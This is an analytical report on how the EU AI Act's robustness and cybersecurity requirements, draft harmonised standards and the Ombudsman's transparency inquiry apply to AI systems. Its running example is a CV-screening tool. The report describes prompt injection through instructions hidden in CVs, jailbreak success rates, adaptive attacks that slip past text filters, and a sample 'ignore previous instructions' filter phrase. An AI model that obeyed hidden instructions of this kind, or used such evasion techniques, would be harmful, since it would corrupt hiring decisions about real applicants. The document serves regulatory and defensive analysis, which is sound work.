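A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote of the national members. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed an exception for AI standards, announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry result was positive, the standards bodies could skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

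This could affect security directly. For example, a researcher might point out during the enquiry that a standard does not cover instructions hidden in the photographs on CVs. Under the exception, the standards bodies could publish it with that gap. If the Commission then cited the standard, providers could benefit from the presumption of conformity while JTC 21 prepared the correction. The announcement does not name the six drafts or mention prEN 18282, so it is unclear whether the cybersecurity standard will go to a formal vote.

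CEN-CENELEC defended the decision as an exceptional and temporary response to the urgent need for AI standards. The working groups would still see each draft, and the enquiry would stay open to everyone. ETUC reports that the Commission supported the measures and attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Urgency was a strong argument in October 2025, when the high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring tools in August 2026, but it is weaker now that the EU has moved that date to December 2027.

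In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, made a separate complaint about secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group objected that the public could not find out whom the members of JTC 21 worked for or read the minutes of their meetings. It also argued that large technology companies dominated the work.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. Her letter to the Commission, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, gives two reasons why the matter is important. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", even though private organisations write them. These organisations also have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the right level of safety and protection of fundamental rights. For the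 hiring tool, one such choice would be how many false rankings a provider may tolerate.

In its reply, the European Commission argued that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the court's ruling on public access does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also argued that publishing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission added that its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and review each finished standard, and that member states and the European Parliament can formally object once a standard has been cited.

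Corporate Europe Observatory had also asked for rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude AI providers, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. This is a fair argument for allowing experts with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers' names secret.

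On the balance of interests, the European Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the membership list there does not include professional affiliations, so outsiders cannot check the survey against the list. In a response attached to the Commission's, CEN-CENELEC confirmed that its rules keep working documents within the participating bodies. It added that it had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, including through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

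In April 2026, Anjinho thanked the Commission for its detailed response of 12 February but wrote that important issues remained, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In particular, she wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

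Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced the decision in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Its title mentions the request, which could give the impression that the Commission lost the case. Neither the Commission nor CEN-CENELEC appears to have responded to the decision by early December, so all their known arguments predate it.

The secrecy also limits what prEN 18282 can prove about Article 15. Its separate heading for detection may reflect a belief that Article 15 requires detection, or only the fact that the word appears in the Act. The minutes might show which, but they are confidential.

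### Whether "where appropriate" excuses a provider

The main objection to the mandatory reading is that it treats a draft standard as law. The cover of prEN 18282 states that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. Even a cited standard is voluntary, and this draft allows alternative measures that a provider can justify. Under the European Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards, a standard should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. A heading in a standard is therefore poor evidence of what the legislature meant by "detect".

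A provider could also rely on the Act's phrase "where appropriate" to argue that good preventive measures make detection unnecessary.

Supporters can concede that the draft does not interpret the Act and still cite it as evidence of good practice. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025, according to ETUC. If a committee of that size publishes a standard with separate measures for detecting and responding to each type of attack, authorities will probably consider it when they judge the state of the art. A provider that did not follow the standard would then have to explain why its system was secure without those measures. This argument will be much stronger once the final text is published, but weaker if the committee removes some of the measures in response to the enquiry.

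"Where appropriate" is best read as requiring a provider that omits a measure to have a reason connected to the system and its risks. A recruitment tool that accepts only multiple-choice answers gives applicants nowhere to write an instruction, so its provider could reasonably omit a detector for hidden text. A provider whose tool reads PDF files from strangers cannot give that reason. It might still omit one measure if others served the same purpose. For example, it could extract text from an image of each page and have staff check a sample of high scores.

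But both safeguards operate while the tool is in use. The phrase may allow a provider to omit any single measure, but it is hard to see how a provider could meet Article 15(5) for this tool with no runtime control at all. The Act's wording does not support the stronger claim that every high-risk system needs all five kinds of measure against every type of attack.

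## The view that the provider chooses the measures

On the proportional reading, the AI Act does not require every kind of measure in every high-risk system, so the provider decides which ones its system needs. The provider must reach an appropriate level of security and be able to justify how it did so, but it may leave out an input filter, a detector or any other runtime control that the system does not need.

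### The argument from the wording and from product-safety law

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and requires the listed measures against AI-specific attacks only "where appropriate". Article 9 accepts that some risk will remain after the provider's measures. Under Recital 64, those measures should be "proportionate and effective". This flexible wording makes it unlikely that the legislature had a fixed set of controls in mind.

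The Act also follows the pattern of other EU product-safety laws. Teichmann (2026) explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that such laws set essential requirements and leave the technical detail to voluntary harmonised standards. For example, the maker of a cutting machine must protect the operator's hands, but it can use a fixed guard or a sensor that stops the blade.

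A fixed list of controls would also become outdated quickly. Legislators adopted the Act in 2024, and the attacks named in Article 15(5) do not include prompt injection, which is now an obvious threat to any language model that reads documents from strangers. A list of required defences would probably be even more outdated. If the Act had required a filter for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", providers would still have to maintain it, even though an applicant can get past it by using other words.

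Such a list would burden providers whose systems attackers can barely reach. A system that reads only numbers from sensors gains nothing from a prompt injection detector, but its provider would still have to buy, test and document one.

### Teichmann's tests for what is appropriate

Teichmann turns the Act's open terms into questions that a provider or an authority can ask. The first is what a reasonable provider should predict, given what it knows about human behaviour and where the system will operate. Teichmann includes attacks by third parties among the things a provider should predict.

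A measure is appropriate if it is effective, meaning that it reduces the risk given current technical knowledge, and proportionate, meaning that the reduction justifies its burden. For proportionality, Teichmann borrows a principle from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a provider must keep reducing a risk until the burden of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

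The state of the art is what competent peers currently do, so the required level rises as defences improve. Teichmann judges the remaining risk partly by the same comparison. A provider will struggle to call a risk acceptable if it has not dealt with it and others have done so in similar systems. If nobody knows how to deal with the risk yet, the provider can argue that it has done what current technology allows.

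### The same tests applied to two systems

The hiring tool reads documents from strangers. By contrast, a system in a closed waterworks might have no internet connection, read pressure sensors and stop a pump when the pressure becomes dangerous. That system is probably high-risk too, because Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water.

| Question | Hiring tool | Waterworks system |
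|---|---|---|
| What should the provider foresee? | Applicants hide text in their CVs, as about 1% did in the hireEZ collection | An intruder, employee or contractor feeds in false readings |
| Which measures are effective? | Comparing the extracted text with the visible page | Rejecting impossible readings and comparing neighbouring sensors |
| Is the burden justified? | Yes, since the comparison costs only some computing time | Yes for these checks, but not for a prompt injection detector, because the system reads no text |
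| What do competent peers do? | hireEZ runs two detectors | In a similar example, a power grid, Teichmann mentions alarms, built-in limits, redundant fail-safes and anomaly detection |
| What risk remains? | An applicant finds a hiding place that the software misses | Someone manipulates several sensors in a consistent way |

The provider of the waterworks system can therefore leave out text filters without much explanation. But it cannot assume the system needs little security, because the Act defines risk by severity as well as probability. A false pressure reading could burst a main and leave a town without water, which is more severe than an applicant missing an interview because of a false ranking. The waterworks system may therefore need a stronger fail-safe than the hiring tool, even if nobody ever attacks the waterworks.

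The plant must also actually be isolated. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, reached Iranian uranium centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. If the waterworks later adds a connection for remote maintenance, the provider can no longer rely on isolation to justify omitting controls.

If the system protected a factory machine instead, other rules would matter more. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the EU's machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, and most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide on euaiact.com, describes the change as a move to a sectoral approach.

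Teichmann suggests that a CV-screening tool might justify simpler human oversight (for instance, periodic audits and an option to override the result) than a system that prioritises emergency patients. These measures are reasonable for ordinary errors but work less well against text that recruiters cannot see.

### Alternatives and guarantees in prEN 18282

Two of the four principles in the draft cybersecurity standard's introduction support the proportional reading. According to Principle 3, security techniques for AI are not equally mature or available for all types of system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures if it can justify them in the technical documentation.

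The principle limits the provider's choice. A provider may replace a technique only if it is not reasonably attainable, and may not simply drop it. Software that compares extracted text with the visible page already exists, so the provider of a hiring tool could not easily call it unattainable. The provider might make that claim about a mathematical guarantee that no CV can manipulate the model. The free extract does not define "reasonably attainable", and it is unclear whether a small company could call a technique unattainable because of its price.

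According to principle 4, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the draft offers no guarantee "against all possible attacks". Its goal is "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" in line with the state of the art. One successful hidden instruction would therefore not prove that the provider had violated the standard.

The order of the clauses in CEN-CENELEC's draft also fits this view, because the provider determines which risks are relevant (clause 9.2) and deals with risk acceptance (clause 9.3) before it selects measures (clause 10). However, European standards conventionally keep requirements out of the introduction. If clause 10 turns out to state that a provider "shall" detect evasion attacks, principle 3 may help the provider choose a technique but probably won't remove the duty.

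### Risk acceptance in prEN 18228

A second draft standard, prEN 18228, covers the risk management system required by Article 9. The public sample of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) contains the scope, the contents list and most of the definitions. The scope requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The contents list shows about four pages on how to set those criteria, with separate processes for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. Providers must also keep a risk management file. Two annexes give guidance, one on fundamental rights and one on the objective evidence behind the criteria.

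The definitions limit the provider's freedom more than the scope suggests. An acceptable risk is one accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", so a company could not meet the definition merely by pointing to its own appetite for risk, though it can under the NIST framework. Harm includes interference with a fundamental right even if the person never learns of it, which matters for applicants who cannot know why they ranked low. The notes on vulnerable groups include people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood and people in temporary circumstances such as job loss, which would cover many job applicants.

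VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, says the draft ranks risk controls in order, with safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. It also says that Article 9 sets no such priority. That is hard to reconcile with Article 9(5), which puts design ahead of control measures.

Providers may also get a catalogue of measures to choose from. According to a project proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard was to include checklists of AI risk sources, harms and countermeasures as a "non-exhaustive overview of the state of the art". By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, listed a checklist for AI risk management as a separate technical report in development. Such a catalogue would fit the proportional reading, because a provider could consult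 it without having to adopt every item.

The draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 March 2027. In Germany, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) invited comments from 11 September to 11 November. No result appears to be public yet. The European Parliament records that the standards bodies missed the Commission's April and August 2025 deadlines for the high-risk standards, so the planned publication date is uncertain.

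### Where the argument is weaker

Cost is the most disputable part of Teichmann's framework. The Act does not use the ALARP formula, and Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", without mentioning cost. Teichmann treats "as far as possible", which appears in Article 15(4), as equivalent to ALARP. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on the Act's risk criteria contrasts "as far as possible", which it describes as stringent, with a reasonableness standard that would let providers consider whether a measure's cost is worth the reduction in risk.

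The final text contains some of both. Article 9(3) covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and recital 64 mentions proportionality. Cost is therefore a better reason for omitting an additional control than for rejecting a safer design. The provider of the hiring tool could hardly refuse to extract text from page images just because this takes more computing power. It could more easily decline to run a second language model as a detector if tests showed that the model doubled the cost per CV and caught almost nothing new.

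The comparison with product-safety law also has a limit, because Article 15(5) does more than set a result. It refers to measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. The provider can choose how to detect manipulated CVs, but is less free to decide not to detect them at all.

A test based on competent peers could also excuse a careless industry. If no vendor checked for hidden text, each could defend its omission by citing the others' practice. The definition of the state of the art in prEN 18228 is better in this respect because it refers to "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" as well as generally accepted good practice. Under that definition, experimental research is not necessarily part of the state of the art.

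### What a provider must show when it omits a control

Suppose the hiring tool has no separate detector for hidden text because it reads every CV from an image of the page, which removes most of the problem the detector would address. This is a legitimate reason, but the provider has to record it in several places.

| Document | What it should show about the missing detector |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Why the provider chose this design, which security measures the tool does have, and dated, signed reports of tests with white, tiny and off-page text |
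| Description of the risk management system, part of the same documentation | How likely and how serious a successful manipulation is, and why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Which kinds of manipulated CV can still change a score |
| Post-market monitoring plan (Article 72) | How the provider will notice that the reason no longer holds |
| EU declaration of conformity (Article 47) | That the tool meets the Act's requirements, for which the provider takes responsibility |

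If the provider has not applied harmonised standards, Annex IV also requires a detailed description of the solutions it adopted instead. Teichmann notes that a provider departing from the standards must show that its solution is equivalent. It is best to write the explanation during development. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, warns that compiling the technical documentation afterwards will be more difficult.

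No authority approves this reasoning before the tool goes on sale. Among the systems listed in Annex III, Article 43 requires an assessment by an outside body only for certain biometric systems, although Teichmann writes that providers that do not use standards often need one. The providers of the hiring tool and the waterworks system both assess their own systems.

The provider has to defend its assessment later if a member state's market surveillance authority asks. Article 21 requires the provider to hand over the information needed to demonstrate conformity, and Article 18 requires it to keep the documentation for ten years. If the provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, it will usually answer to the Commission's AI Office instead. The AI Office's enforcement procedure is still taking shape, and Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation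 on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to a draft of the rules.

### Whether self-assessment excuses inaction

A provider may call whatever it has already done proportionate, because it saves money by estimating the risk as low and an authority may never ask to see the file. The confidentiality of the standards committee's minutes also matters. The complainant to the European Ombudsman had asked for the minutes of Working Group 2, which is responsible for prEN 18228, including the standard's process for setting acceptability criteria.

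Defenders of the proportional reading can reply that an authority can compare the provider's measures with those of other providers, reject the provider's reasons and order it to correct or withdraw the system. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information is a separate offence, with fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority under Article 85, although few applicants will suspect that someone else's CV contained a hidden instruction.

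The Act requires even a provider that considers its Annex III system exempt from the high-risk rules, as the maker of a simple CV parser might, to document its assessment and register the system. It would be strange if a provider subject to the high-risk rules could leave out a security measure without giving a reason.

The reply is convincing only if authorities ask for evidence and not just an explanation such as "few applicants try this". To support that claim, the provider could run a detector on 3,000 stored CVs without building it into the product. If the detector were reliable and found nothing, the provider could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of its applicants hid text, compared with about one in 100 in the hireEZ collection. It would have to repeat the check from time to time, because applicants could learn to hide text after the first check.

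## The view that the required level cannot yet be tested

The mandatory and proportional readings both assume that someone can tell whether a system has reached an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity. Some researchers doubt this. They accept that Article 15 creates a duty but argue that its terms do not match what engineers measure, and that there is no agreed way to measure how well a language model resists attack.

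### Legal terms and engineering terms

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the wording of Article 15 with the vocabulary of machine learning. Engineers call a model robust if it keeps performing well when its inputs change for any reason. They call this adversarial robustness if an attacker causes the change, and non-adversarial robustness if the change has another cause, such as a hospital buying a new X-ray machine. The Act uses "robustness" only for the non-adversarial kind.

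| Cause of the wrong output | Term in the Act | Closest term in machine learning | In the hiring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intends it | Robustness, Article 15(4) | Non-adversarial robustness | Applicants start using a CV layout that was rare in the training data |
| Somebody intends it | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) | Adversarial robustness | An applicant hides an instruction in a CV |

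Nolte and colleagues offer this mapping as a simplification, since cybersecurity in the Act also covers other matters, such as model theft. The mapping works for most cases, but it depends on intent, which is not visible in a file. Article 15(4) applies if invisible filler text came with a downloaded template, but Article 15(5) applies if the applicant typed the same words to get a better score. Someone who tests the tool on a hundred CVs with hidden text therefore cannot tell which paragraph the result falls under.

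The difference can matter because Nolte and colleagues consider paragraph 4 slightly stricter than paragraph 5. They suggest that a provider has more control over its own faults than over attackers. In theory, the same tool processing the same CV could fail one standard and meet the other. A provider can avoid the problem by designing for the stricter standard.

The AI Act's split between robustness and resistance to attack is fairly recent. The 2019 ethics guidelines that preceded the Act treated resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness", and recital 27 still does. The split also fits poorly with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cyber threats to include accidents as well as attacks, so Nolte and colleagues expect confusion about certificates issued under that law. The practical effect should be small, because under Article 42(2) of the AI Act a certificate counts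 only for the requirements it covers.

A more serious mismatch is that the Act regulates systems, while most machine-learning research tests models. Hidden text, for instance, enters the hiring tool during text extraction, before the model receives anything, so a good score for the language model alone is weak evidence that the tool is robust. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and combine the results. But there is no standard way to combine them, and the components can depend on each other.

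The meaning of "consistent" performance is also unclear. Engineers often measure consistency by variance, or how widely results spread around their average. By that measure, a tool that followed 40% of hidden instructions every month would be perfectly consistent. The Act must mean consistency at an appropriate level, but that leaves open what the level is. The Act also does not define "lifecycle", which may include design and decommissioning or only the years of use. The difference hardly matters for attacks through CVs, since both readings include the years of use.

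Nolte and colleagues also propose a test for the Act's undefined term "AI-specific vulnerabilities". A weakness is AI-specific if replacing the AI model with fixed rules written by people would remove it. A rule that counts keywords would ignore "rank me first", so the weakness behind that attack is AI-specific. The same rule would still count a hidden list of invented skills, the most common kind of hidden text in the hireEZ collection. Such lists would therefore fall outside the measures listed at the end of Article 15(5), though that paragraph's first sentence could still cover them.

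### Robustness of what, and to what

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that better definitions alone will not help, because no system is robust in general. A tester has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system should withstand ("robustness to what"). Both depend on the use case, the data and the type of model.

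They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. The first concerned kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its researchers tested the model against six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the second, researchers trained a model to recognise signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams could report that they had tested robustness, but the first had not tested its model on a different population in this way, and the second had not tested its model against attacks.

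The provider of the hiring tool would face similar choices. It could require the score to stay stable, or only the list of the top five candidates. It could test against hidden text, unusual layouts or translated CVs. A tool might do well on one combination of requirement and test and badly on another.

Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose layered standards. A general standard would set principles and terms, and standards for each domain would list the relevant disturbances and how to test for them. The standards bodies would maintain a repository of current methods, benchmarks and experience from regulatory sandboxes, where providers test systems under an authority's supervision. Providers could suggest new methods, which would remain informal until the next official update.

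This would give a recruitment software company much more guidance than Article 15 does. The proposal also has support in the Commission's request to the standards bodies, in which the Commission asks for at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. Its weakness is the time it would take, because the general standards are already late and a further set for each domain would need experts whom the committees have struggled to find.

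### What the requirements name and what they leave open

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, asked how much of the Act's section on high-risk requirements concerns risks particular to AI. They split Articles 8 to 15 into single obligations, using the paragraph structure and the verbs "shall", "must" and "may", and obtained 111 candidates. They then removed Article 8, which only requires compliance with the other articles, along with permissions, duties of the Commission and other bodies, and sentences that just introduce a list. This left 87 requirements.

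Four raters sorted the 87 requirements into those that address an AI-specific risk, those for a process and those for a document. The researchers weighted each vote by the rater's stated confidence. Only 27 requirements ended up in the first group, compared with 40 for processes and 20 for documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9 were classed as process requirements. Of the eight in Article 15, six were classed as addressing AI-specific risks, one as a process requirement and one as a document requirement.

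Two researchers then merged the raters' descriptions into a list of 40 risk sources. Ten come from Article 15, including data poisoning, model poisoning and "adversarial input". The EU's 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Articles 9 and 15, so the counts for these two articles still hold.

The classification is less certain than the exact figures make it look. The raters agreed substantially overall (0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but least on the AI-specific group (0.61). All four were AI engineers or researchers from the same institution. A lawyer might have classified Article 9(5) differently, for example, because it requires safer design as well as a procedure.

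Schnitzer and colleagues' list of risks shows that the Act is fairly specific about which attacks a system should resist, and they do not argue that Article 15 is untestable. The critics' objection is about how much resistance is enough, which cannot be determined from a list of risks.

### A measure that suits images

For image classifiers, researchers do have an agreed measure. They limit how much an attacker may change each picture and count how many pictures the model still labels correctly:

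robust accuracy(ε) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here N is the number of test pictures, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is its correct label and f is the classifier. The attacker adds a change δ, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. The bracket equals 1 if the label stays correct under every permitted change, and 0 otherwise. A common limit is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If a model labels 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly, but only 600 stay correct under every permitted change, its accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%.

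The limit makes sense for images because a change that small does not alter what a person sees, so the correct label for the panda image stays the same. A tester can also adjust pixel values gradually in the direction that increases the model's error. Nobody can try every permitted change, and a weak search misses some that cause errors, so the measured figure can be too high but not too low.

The choice of metric affects which model counts as more robust. Nolte and colleagues note that engineers often measure robustness as the difference between accuracy on normal and on altered data. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and another's from 60% to 58%. The second counts as more robust because it loses less, although the first is right more often even under attack.

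The measure also covers only small pixel changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to these changes as necessary for security but not sufficient, since a real attacker can alter a picture in other ways. They add that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of research.

### Why text has no comparable measure

Text has no equivalent of a small change in an image's brightness. Adding the single word "never" to "I have managed a team" reverses the claim, yet a whole CV can be translated without changing its meaning. Researchers can limit the number of altered words or characters, but that doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same.

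Defences against prompt injection are even harder to test, because the attacker does not have to stay close to an original input. A job applicant, for example, writes the whole CV and can add any instruction, in any language, at any length. Rando and colleagues call such attackers unbounded and consider it inherently difficult to create a standard test problem for defences against them.

A tester could set an artificial limit, such as hidden passages of up to 50 tokens. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ passages of exactly 50 tokens. The gradual search that works for pixels works poorly for text because there is nothing halfway between two words. Rando and colleagues reported that people still found stronger attacks on language models than automated methods did, so a test result also depended on the testers' skill. That may change as language models get better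 at writing attacks.

The hiring tool is in one way easier to test than a general chatbot. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and that model also makes mistakes. The provider of the hiring tool can score the same CV with and without the hidden line. Text that a recruiter cannot see should not change the score, so any change beyond the model's normal variation is a failure. This test does not work for visible self-promotion, because there is no correct weight for a confident opening paragraph.

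### What an attack success rate leaves out

Without a limit on the input, testers usually report the share of attacks that succeed. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, write it in a form that shows what it depends on:

risk(M, π, λ) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[ trial i succeeds within λ steps ]

M is the model, π the method of attack and λ the number of attempts the attacker may make in each trial. Suppose the attack always succeeds on the first attempt against one model and only on the tenth against another. Its success rate is 100% against both models if λ is 10, but 100% against the first and 0% against the second if λ is 1.

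The same effect applies to the 2% limit used as an example for Article 9. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once about 18% of the time with ten attempts and about 64% of the time with 50.

Which of two models is more robust can also depend on the method of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, on a small Qwen model and on a version with extra safety training. An attack that optimises a string of characters succeeded 67% of the time against the safety-trained version and 36% against the original. An attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt succeeded 75% of the time against the safety-trained version and 98% against the original.

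Ehghaghi and colleagues propose also measuring the attacker's effort, by counting the calculations an attack needs before it succeeds half the time. Three attacks all reached a 100% success rate against one model without safety training, but the computing they needed to reach 50% varied about sixfold. This measure is a better guide to security against attackers who pay for computing, but it is less useful for job applicants, who can copy a working line from a website for free. Applicants may also test versions on a similar model at home, where the hiring tool's logs don't record their attempts.

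The success rate also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. An attacker who knew about the filter for white text, for example, could get past it with one-point type. Adaptive attacks use such knowledge, so the success rate of copied examples is weak evidence of whether an adaptive attack would succeed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of this kind often do not support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because the success rates are not comparable or do not measure what they should.

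Test results can also become outdated if the supplier updates the language model without notice, because last month's success rate was measured on a different version of the tool.

### Thresholds that the provider sets

One answer to the critics is that the Act does not need a universal number, because Article 9(8) requires each provider to set its own metrics and thresholds before testing. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns this idea into a formula for the share of tests that a system must pass:

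required pass rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated loss)

The provider states the claimed rate in its technical documentation and also declares how much that rate may fall. The floor comes from the state of the art, for instance from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard. Suppose the provider claims that its tool resists 98% of hidden instructions and declares that this rate may fall by three percentage points. If the floor is 90%, the tool must resist at least 95%. If the provider claimed only 85%, the floor would apply and the tool would have to resist at least 90%.

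The formula lets others inspect the provider's choices, though *Governance-as-Code* acknowledges that those choices remain subjective. The formula's weak point is that it needs a minimum level, and no harmonised standard yet sets one for instructions hidden in CVs. Without a minimum, a provider can claim a low level and only have to meet that.

Article 9(8) therefore settles who chooses the threshold and when, but does not make the results comparable. One provider could allow 2% of attacks to succeed and test with white text copied from the internet. Another could allow 10% but give its testers full knowledge of the filter and 50 attempts each. The second provider's tool may well be more secure, although its figure looks worse. An authority would need to know the number of attempts, the attack methods and what the testers knew to interpret either threshold.

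A threshold based on probability also measures typical attacks, while Article 15(5) requires resilience against attempts by people who look for the unusual attack that works. Rando and colleagues make a similar distinction, accepting that newer models may be harder to attack on average but seeing barely any improvement in the worst case.

Test methods are available. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists stress testing, drift detection (checking whether incoming data has changed) and red-teaming, among others. But under its entry for red-teaming, an assessor examines whether adversarial testing takes place, so a provider could pass that check even if its tool failed the test.

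### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

Benchmarks are meant to make results comparable, but Article 15(2) sets no deadline for the Commission to encourage them. The paragraph also does not mention cybersecurity, which matters more if Nolte and colleagues are right that "robustness" in the Act means resistance to accidental faults. Benchmarks for attacks would then be covered only as "other" performance metrics. Nolte and colleagues still assume that the paragraph covers cybersecurity, and this is the more sensible reading, since providers most need a common measure for attacks.

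As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any benchmark or measurement method specifically under Article 15(2). The closest work is on general-purpose models. According to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, the Commission's research arm has published six studies with methods and benchmarks that could shape how the Act's rules for such models are enforced. These methods and benchmarks might help a company choose the language model for its hiring tool, but they would not test the text extraction through which hidden instructions enter.

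Punzi and colleagues anticipate this gap in their checklist for recruitment systems. They ask whether the provider has looked for EU-approved benchmarks and, if none exist, how it justifies its own choice, for example by comparison with the academic literature. They also ask whether the provider can update its metrics if official ones appear later. A provider can answer these questions today, but two providers may reasonably give different answers.

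Official benchmarks would help only for a while. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Developers can also train a model or tune a filter on published attacks, and the tool would then do well on the benchmark but might still fail against attacks with new wording.

### Standards in preparation

The standards bodies plan to supply some of what is missing, including the acceptance criteria in the draft cybersecurity standard. The same committee is preparing a separate standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has written a non-binding guide to robustness for use until the harmonised standards are ready, and singles out prEN 18229-2 as a particularly important reference.

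DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, lists the German edition of that draft for January 2027. The page's summary describes a standard on transparency, probably by mistake, so it doesn't show what the draft covers. If the remaining steps took as long as those planned for the risk management standard, and citation took three months, providers could rely on the standard from about October 2027, weeks before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools. DIN also lists a newer project for a fifth part on robustness alone, which began in August 2026 and has no draft yet.

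The committee's division of work repeats the split that Nolte and colleagues criticise. Working Group 4 is responsible for accuracy and robustness, while Working Group 5 wrote the cybersecurity draft, according to the draft's CEN-CENELEC foreword. Unless the two groups coordinate their tests, a provider might have to test hidden filler text under one standard and hidden instructions under the other, with different metrics for the same weakness.

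The ISO/IEC draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* covers statistical methods, which estimate how a network behaves by trying many possible inputs. These methods suit random faults better than attacks. Suppose one in a million hidden passages manipulates the hiring tool. A test with 10,000 random passages would have a 99% chance of finding none. But an applicant who found one could use it in every application and post it online.

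### Enforcement without an agreed measure

Authorities can enforce Article 15 even though the metrics are missing. Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also requires an "appropriate" level of security without giving a figure, and authorities have fined companies under it for years. A hiring tool that ranks an applicant first because of one sentence in white text copied from a website is insecure by any metric an authority might choose.

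It is harder to judge a tool that resisted everything its provider tried. Suppose an authority's testers know how the filter works and get past it at the 500th attempt. The provider can show that the tool met the threshold set beforehand, and the authority can reply that the provider's testers were too weak. There is no agreed number of attempts, or level of attacker knowledge, that the tool must withstand. The result is best judged against what real attackers would do. Few applicants would make 500 attempts for one job, but thousands of applicants sharing their results could easily make that many.

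## Whose attacks count and who must act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires resilience only against attacks by "unauthorised third parties", and the Act defines neither "unauthorised" nor "third party". If the phrase does not cover a job applicant who hides text in a CV, the provider of the hiring tool has no duty under that paragraph to make the tool resist the attack.

### What "unauthorised third parties" could mean

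Elsewhere the Act seems to use "third party" for anyone other than the provider. Article 25(1) refers to a "distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party", which suggests that even the employer using the hiring tool is a third party. The GDPR defines the term more narrowly, excluding the person whose data an organisation processes and staff authorised to process the data. For the hiring tool, that would rule out both the applicant and the recruiter. The broader meaning is more likely, because the AI Act refers expressly to the GDPR when it borrows a definition, as it does for "personal data" and "profiling", and it does not do so for "third party".

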